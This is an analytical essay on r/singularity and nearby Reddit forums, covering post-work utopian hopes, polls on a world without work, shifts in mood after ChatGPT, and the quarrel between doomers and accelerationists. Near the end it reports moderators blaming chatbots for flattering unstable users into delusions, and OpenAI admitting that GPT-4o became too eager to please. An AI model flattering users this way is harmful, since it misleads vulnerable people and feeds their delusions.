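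The answers show that refusing to enter the machine is poor evidence of what people value, because many would also refuse to leave it. But the samples were small, and the answers don't show that people place no value on reality, since about half the students in the neutral version chose to leave without knowing what they would find. Today's reluctance to use FDVR may not last once people have grown up with it. By the same reasoning, people who stay inside for years may be staying out of habit, which wouldn't prove that the life was good.

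### Luxury communism and the Culture

FALGSC, or "fully automated luxury gay space communism", grew out of a serious slogan, "fully automated luxury communism". According to Know Your Meme's *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, the British writer Aaron Bastani posted a video explaining the original slogan in November 2014, and *The Guardian* interviewed him about it the following March. Nobody seems to know who added "gay" and "space", but shirts with the full phrase were on sale by the summer of 2015. In late 2016 people on two other Reddit forums asked what it meant, and one of the threads drew 1,821 votes. The top comment in that thread compared the idea to the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels.

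The comparison is a good one because people in the Culture have almost unlimited goods, don't need to work, and can change their bodies at will, including their sex. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where they live. Know Your Meme similarly explains "gay" in the slogan as referring to a society where gender norms have faded so far that the difference between gay and straight hardly matters.

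"Communism" here means that everyone would own the machines in common and have a claim on what they produce. With a UBI, companies could keep the machines, and the government would tax them to pay for it. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) describes Bastani's view as being that automation creates abundance, but people still have to win control of it through class struggle. Boucher and McAvan consider even this naive, because it treats AI as a gift that the public can collect after companies have built it for their own purposes.

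Members who expect companies to deliver the utopia can still like the slogan "fully automated luxury gay space communism" (FALGSC) if they ignore the class struggle. Most of the other words describe technology or comfort, so a person can like it without thinking much about ownership. The Culture novels make this easier because their citizens already live in abundance, and readers don't have to watch anyone take the factories from their owners. Because the slogan is also a joke, members can write "FALGSC" without saying whether they mean the communism, and probably only some of them do.

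Technology executives have done something similar with Banks himself. He was a socialist who hated the super-rich, yet Boucher and McAvan list Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among his admirers. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels suit these readers because benevolent machines govern on everyone's behalf, which makes democratic politics look unnecessary. This is a plausible reading of the books, but it is harder to show that they changed what anyone did, since the executives may simply enjoy them.

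### Whether the hope is a religion

An approaching event that will end work, disease and death sounds a lot like heaven, as critics have said since the "rapture for nerds" joke. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in six subreddits: r/singularity, r/Futurology, r/Transhumanism, r/ArtificialInteligence, r/AskPhilosophy and r/Christianity. They call treating AI as something divine "GPTheology."

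The researchers searched for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecy, and prayer or ritual. For each theme they took the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments each, which left 2,051 texts after cleaning. A language model then extracted 7,857 "religious or spiritual points" from these texts, almost four per text. Finally, a program repeatedly merged the most similar statements and summarised each merged pair, producing 29 trees, each with a general narrative at the root and the Reddit statements as its leaves.

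Chereș and colleagues describe several narratives on the forum, including a utopian one in which users imagine a kindly superintelligence abolishing "scarcity, work, and suffering". One user joked about gladly serving AI overlords in return for a life in which you could "follow your passion without working". Mind uploading is a separate hope, a way to "escape death".

These results show that such talk exists, but not how common it is. Searching for "worship AI" and "Church of AI" will find religious language even on a forum where hardly anyone uses it, and the researchers instructed the model to extract religious points from whatever the searches returned. They argue that users' own religious wording shows the framing arose "organically", but their search terms selected for that wording. One of the prophecy searches was "Singularity is near", which is almost the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book,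 so it could have picked up ordinary questions about the book.

The anthropologist Beth Singler used fieldwork to study how people at a transhumanist conference and on LessWrong respond emotionally to the expected arrival of superintelligence. Her 2019 article, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, describes both hope and despair. The two groups share some interests, and perhaps some members, with r/singularity, but a conference attracts committed believers, while most r/singularity members joined after ChatGPT's release.

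A forecast can closely resemble prophecy and still come true. Someone in 1950 who predicted the eradication of smallpox would have sounded like a preacher promising a world without plague, but by 1980 the disease was gone. Whether machines will do nearly all paid work depends on robots, costs and politics, not on how the people predicting it feel. The comparison with prophecy also applies equally to people who expect AI to destroy humanity, so it can't favour one side.

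The charge is more useful as a warning about evidence. If the hope of an end to toil and death appeals to people for the same reasons that heaven does, many of them would believe in it whether or not the arguments were good, so four million members would be no reason to think the forecast true. How people respond when a date passes or starts to look wrong also matters. The administrator who gave up on 2039 was treating it as an ordinary forecast, unlike someone who always expects the singularity within a few years.

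### Whether other people want this life

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 2026) reports results from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. The firm asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Welcome a world without work | 20% |
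| Unsure about a world without work | 15% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

With a sample this size, the margin of error on the 65 percent is about two points either way. Most respondents also rejected the Culture's system of government, in which superintelligent machines run things for everyone's benefit. But 20 percent of 270 million adults is 54 million people, more than 13 times the forum's worldwide membership, so an idea that is unpopular nationally can still have more than enough supporters to dominate a subreddit.

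Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose control over their lives, because their labour gives them leverage they would not have as dependants of the state. That may be right, and it matches Laine's argument about bargaining power, but the percentages don't show respondents' reasons. Some may have pictured poverty. Others may like their colleagues, or may prefer the life they know, as people do when asked about the experience machine. Plenty of workers look forward to living without paid work in retirement, but retirement usually follows a career and comes with a pension they feel they have earned.

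The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports on an earlier and larger Blue Rose survey, which asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Young people and non-voters were the keenest on being free to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30 percent of either group saw it as a good thing. Respondents strongly supported the idea that jobs give people dignity and purpose, and they preferred a government jobs guarantee to a UBI. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, also found Americans worried that AI would hollow out the meaning of work.

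On ownership, however, the answers were close to Bastani's. The most popular arrangement in the larger Blue Rose survey was an equal share of the robots for every citizen, and even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. These two polls suggest that Americans find FALGSC's shared ownership more appealing than its full automation.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, criticised another Blue Rose survey for testing a political advertisement that said AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. That complaint is fair, but it does not show that the November figures are wrong. ITIF also dismissed a question about superintelligence as a science-fiction hypothetical, an objection that applies to both polls on work. Few people have thought hard about a world without jobs, so their answers could change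 a good deal if jobs began to disappear.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has sketched a future in which people work less but still work. A reader of The Bully Pulpit suggested a four-day, 32-hour week, which would spread the remaining jobs among more people. Someone who rejects a world without work could still be delighted with a three-day weekend. Working hours in rich countries have fallen a long way since the nineteenth century, and few people want the old hours back.

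Workers in Krier's future would also keep some of the leverage that Laine and Teslo fear they will lose, since people who work 15 hours a week can still strike. They would keep it only as long as employers had a reason to hire them, either because machines couldn't do everything or because customers wanted a human. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, argues that people should decide which changes they want from AGI before it transforms society. Many of those polled would probably choose to keep a job, with shorter hours and a share in the machines.

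## How the mood changed after ChatGPT, and the quarrel with doomers

Most of r/singularity's members joined from the general public after ChatGPT's release, and the polls suggest that most of the public doesn't want a world without work. By 2025 some of Reddit's keenest supporters of AI considered the forum too sceptical and had started their own. The mood may have changed because newcomers were less optimistic than existing members, because longtime members changed their minds once AI began to threaten their own jobs, or because the optimists left.

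New members alone could change a forum's mood a lot. Suppose a forum has 150,000 members, 10 percent of whom dislike the idea of a world without work. Then 850,000 people join, 65 percent of whom dislike it, the same share as among Americans in general. The share of all members who dislike it would rise to 57 percent without anyone changing their mind. The real effect would be smaller, because people who join a forum about the singularity probably like the idea more than the average American does.

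Researchers could separate the explanations by following individual accounts. If dilution changed the mood, people who joined before ChatGPT would still write as hopefully as before. If fear for their jobs changed it, the same people's comments would become gloomier. If the optimists left, they would stop posting on r/singularity and start posting elsewhere. Kim and colleagues separated newcomers from longtime users in this way when they studied Reddit's views on basic income, but their data end five months before ChatGPT's release. A cruder test is to check when the mood changed. Dilution should have been strongest in 2023 and 2024, when most of today's members joined, and departures can explain only what happened after the optimists had somewhere else to go.

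### Before and just after ChatGPT

In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, r/singularity users shared predictions for the coming year in a thread. The user who started it had followed the idea of the singularity since 2014 and hoped to exist one day as an uploaded mind. Commenters expected OpenAI's GPT-4 to be the biggest event in AI (102 points) and image generators to learn to draw hands (56 points). Somebody joked that AGI would come out on 1 January, "much to everyone's surprise". But one commenter expected the average person's 2023 to look much like 2022 (24 points), and others worried about information warfare. One member suspected that Google was holding back a stronger model, partly because of how the public would react to "jobs going away".

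In another thread that month, forecasts for the singularity ranged from four years to never. One doubter replied to the four-year forecast that their debit card would probably expire first. A member who worked in automation hoped their sector would be among the last to lose jobs, and another expected extreme social turmoil because the United States would never pass a basic income. Another noted that artists were now posting on the forum because they feared for their jobs. Anxiety about work had therefore reached r/singularity with the image generators of 2022, before ChatGPT. Assuming that the old forum was uniformly cheerful would exaggerate the later change in mood.

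Around March 2023, a newcomer started a thread called *Skeptical yet uninformed. New to the scene*. One user replied that the first step of the singularity had already begun, and that a single open-source language model trying to improve its own code would be enough to "start the engine". A doubtful newcomer and an enthusiastic reply fit the dilution explanation, though the enthusiast may also have been new.

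*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, a larger study of the same months, collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, dated from 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, to 8 June 2023. A fifth of them, 6,797, came from r/singularity, more than from any other forum. They were written by 2,674 people, when the forum had about 955,000 members. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, while the reverse was true on r/technology and r/Futurology. The forum had already grown enormously, so if newcomers were making it less optimistic, they hadn't yet made it negative overall.

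The researchers also sorted the comments by topic. Across all the forums, comments about AI and job automation were more often negative than positive, while comments about AI's potential impact on society leaned positive. Job automation accounted for 581 comments, less than 2 percent of the total. The largest topic, with 1,488 comments, was whether AI is conscious or intelligent.

These results call for caution, partly because ChatGPT itself labelled the comments as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels scored 0.7 out of 1 for accuracy when the researchers checked them against 200 comments they had labelled by hand. Even a perfect label would be ambiguous on this subject, because a person who writes that AI will wipe out every office job may be dreading it or looking forward to it, and on r/singularity the second is a real possibility. The researchers also had no comments from before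 ChatGPT, so they could describe the mood during the influx but not how much it had changed.

Jiebo Luo, who led the research, told the University of Rochester that opinions ran stronger on technology forums because commenters there knew more about the subject. He compared them to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who is very pessimistic, and Sam Altman, who is much more hopeful. Greater knowledge may explain why people hold firm views, but not why a forum would become gloomier, since Hinton and Altman both know a great deal and reached opposite conclusions.

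Researchers classified 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from LessWrong, a different community, written in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They separated abstract risks, such as a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal, from tangible ones, such as criminals using today's models to write malware. Tangible risks rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent of posts. GPT-4's release in March 2023 had a similar but weaker effect.

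LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, so an influx of unscreened newcomers is a less likely cause of the change there than on r/singularity. This gives some support to the idea that capable AI changes what existing members worry about. But the tangible risks discussed on LessWrong were mostly about misuse, not unemployment. The researchers also concluded that LessWrong had not split into camps, because 94 percent of authors had written about both kinds of risk. That figure includes many posts that were hard to classify, and among the clearest posts the share fell to 2.3 percent. The evidence that the subject changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that no camps formed.

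### Doomers, decels and accelerationists

A doomer expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, while "decel" and "accelerationist" describe how fast a person wants developers to go. A doomer might not be a decel, for example because they think nobody can stop the disaster. Someone who doesn't believe AI will kill anyone might still want a slowdown to protect call-centre workers.

Accelerationists often call anybody who urges caution a "doomer" or a "decel". Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* notes that many of the people they dismiss are longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. Longtermists also hope that AGI will bring a utopia, but they first want to be very sure that it won't destroy humanity. They disagree with hopeful members of r/singularity mostly about how to reach that utopia. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological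 Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that accelerationists use "decel" to avoid debate. That complaint is fair, though their critics can also avoid debate by calling the hope for a singularity a religion.

Accelerationists disagree among themselves too. Many expect AI to make people healthier and richer, as earlier technology did. A few would accept machines replacing humanity as the next stage in a long progression towards greater intelligence, a view that offers little to people hoping for a basic income.

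The forum also uses "doomer" loosely, for people with two different fears. Some pessimists think AI will escape human control, while others think it will work as its owners intend and the owners will keep the gains. An AI that always obeyed its owner would reassure the first group but alarm the second. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download might spread the gains, but more people could then lose control of one. Slower development could appeal to both groups, since it would leave more time for safety research and for workers to secure a share of the gains while they still have bargaining power.

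Both fears came up in an archived Reddit thread from about January 2023, in which an opponent of AI art argued with a defender of transhumanism. The defender accepted that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous, but thought a ban was hopeless because the United States, China and other countries all wanted AGI for national security. The defender concluded that researchers should concentrate on making AI serve human interests. The opponent replied that a few AI systems or people would gain an advantage and that their control would "snowball", as it had for the large technology companies.

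The defender called technology "the great equalizer". They argued that a middle-class person today lives better than a medieval king, and that the gap between that person and a billionaire is smaller than the gap between a peasant and a king. They said Ethiopia avoided colonisation because it had obtained guns, even though European guns were better, and that weaker AI systems might likewise hold a stronger one in check. The defender wanted the technology spread widely to counter concentrated power, but admitted that their greatest fear was that ordinary people could use it to make dangerous AIs and "super viruses".

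### Whether delay costs lives

Accelerationists argue that slowing AI down kills people, because patients are dying of diseases that a more capable AI might help to cure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an extreme version of this argument in a 2023 manifesto, which 404 Media covered in *marc andreesen manifesto says ai regulation is a form of murder*.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe can't be undone. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but no cure helps anybody after extinction. Both sides are counting lives, so their arguments can be compared on the same scale.

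About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 20 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so on these assumptions the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent should favour waiting, because that would save 82 million lives on average. But if they put the whole risk at 0.1 percent, they should not, because even removing it completely would save only 8.2 million. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger.

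The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay. Clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug, and researchers can use narrower AI tools to look for medicines without building AGI. It may also overstate the benefit of delay. If one country pauses and its rivals don't, the risk may hardly fall. Advanced AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, in which case a delay would leave them exposed for longer.

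*Why They Disagree* (2025) mapped the reasoning on both sides of the debate over AI risk. On whether precaution is premature, the optimists' most common argument was that other catastrophic threats outweigh the danger from AI. Five speakers made it. Four argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. Two thought that nobody could validly put a probability on AI doom, because the scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms.

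If those two are right, the numbers above are guesses, but governments would still have to choose whether to go faster or slower. Refusing to estimate a risk doesn't show that it is zero. Accelerationists often point out that, historically, technology has greatly improved human health and wealth. But that is mostly the record of those who controlled the technology. Colonised peoples and farm animals fared badly against others with more advanced tools, and they may be the closer comparison for people facing a superintelligence.

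### r/accelerate and the optimists who left

According to Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as an alternative for supporters of AI and the singularity who found r/singularity and r/Futurology too sceptical. If so, their departure can't have started the change in mood, because they were reacting to it. It could still have made the change larger.

The rule "No decels or neutrals allowed" comes from another, much smaller forum, which Notifier listed as having 125 members in January 2026. According to its description, r/singularity and several other forums had become "overpopulated", so the founders evidently blamed newcomers.

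In the same listing, the forum that appears to be r/accelerate had only 0.8 percent as many members as r/singularity. Still, readers would probably have noticed if even a thousand frequent and enthusiastic commenters had left r/singularity, because most members never write. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, only 2,674 people wrote the r/singularity comments about AI that the Rochester researchers collected. Some people may also have joined r/accelerate without leaving r/singularity.

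The mood was apparently still changing in early 2025, when a commenter on LessWrong thought r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning more worried about the dangers of AI. The comment was a reply to a post complaining that Kat Woods was sharing AI-safety memes across Reddit. The person complaining knew of no way to see what a subreddit's front page had shown in the past, which makes a change in its culture hard to measure, and added that people who dislike the content may leave. Memes from a few busy posters could also make a forum look more worried than its members are. An influx of newcomers is another possible explanation, since the change followed the forum's fastest year of growth.

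r/accelerate's moderators also had trouble with people who were too enthusiastic. In 2025 they announced that they had banned "over 100" users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. A moderator blamed chatbots for flattering people with unstable personalities. The moderators called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, Latin Times reported, after a term in a self-published paper about AI feedback loops. OpenAI had recently admitted that its GPT-4o model had become too eager to please.

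The moderators' figure is a count of bans, not of people with delusions, because the moderators aren't doctors and were judging strangers by their posts. It also doesn't show that hoping for a life without work makes anyone ill. Still, these moderators wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and had no obvious reason to invent a problem with chatbots.

### Reddit's AI forums in 2026

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 posts from 20 forums about AI companies and their products, dated October 2022 to December 2025. The forums did not include r/singularity. Of the posts in which the study measured sentiment towards a model, 38 percent were negative and 20 percent positive. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27 to 46 percent over the period, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49 to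 27 percent between late 2023 and late 2025.

Many Reddit users were therefore reacting to particular products rather than turning against AI in general. OpenAI, for example, faced a backlash when it replaced a popular model with GPT-5. A person can be furious about that and still expect machines to end the need to work. Some of the gloom on r/singularity may come from this kind of anger at products, which none of the three explanations covers.

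Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included r/singularity among the four general AI forums they studied in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They used a language model to find toxic posts, meaning posts rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. In the general forums, 4.4 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 30.0 percent in forums devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. Most toxic posts in the general forums attacked AI systems and companies, while 67.2 percent of those in the pro-AI forums attacked people who oppose AI.

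These figures suggest that the quarrel with doomers is much milder on r/singularity than it would be in a forum devoted to it. But Zhang and colleagues left out comments, which is where most arguments happen, and their sample doesn't include r/accelerate. They also removed deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words of text, which together eliminated more than two thirds of the posts from r/singularity, probably including most of its picture memes.

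The Lurk Report describes the forum in more detail, but it is one writer's reading of a single month that spring. Robotics threads were the busiest, though many commenters were unimpressed by demonstrations. Under a post about a company producing humanoid robots, one wrote that making them "reliably complete tasks in the real world" was a different problem. Members also argued about whether an AI-assisted result on one of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems should change their forecasts. The writer thought the forum's old fight between accelerationists and sceptics had become a fight about what counts as evidence.

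The writer also saw discussion shift from basic income to ownership. One commenter argued that a UBI "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and wanted the public to own a share of the world's businesses. This is the second kind of pessimism, the fear that owners will keep the gains, and people who hold it can still want the machines built quickly. The opponent of AI art had made a similar argument in early 2023, but it may have become more common since then.

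If the mood on r/singularity did change, newcomers are unlikely to be the main reason. The Hive Index estimated in July 2026 that about 240,000 people had joined in the past year, or 6 percent of the membership. Unless they commented far more than other members, most of those now asking who will own the machines were already on the forum when its growth slowed.
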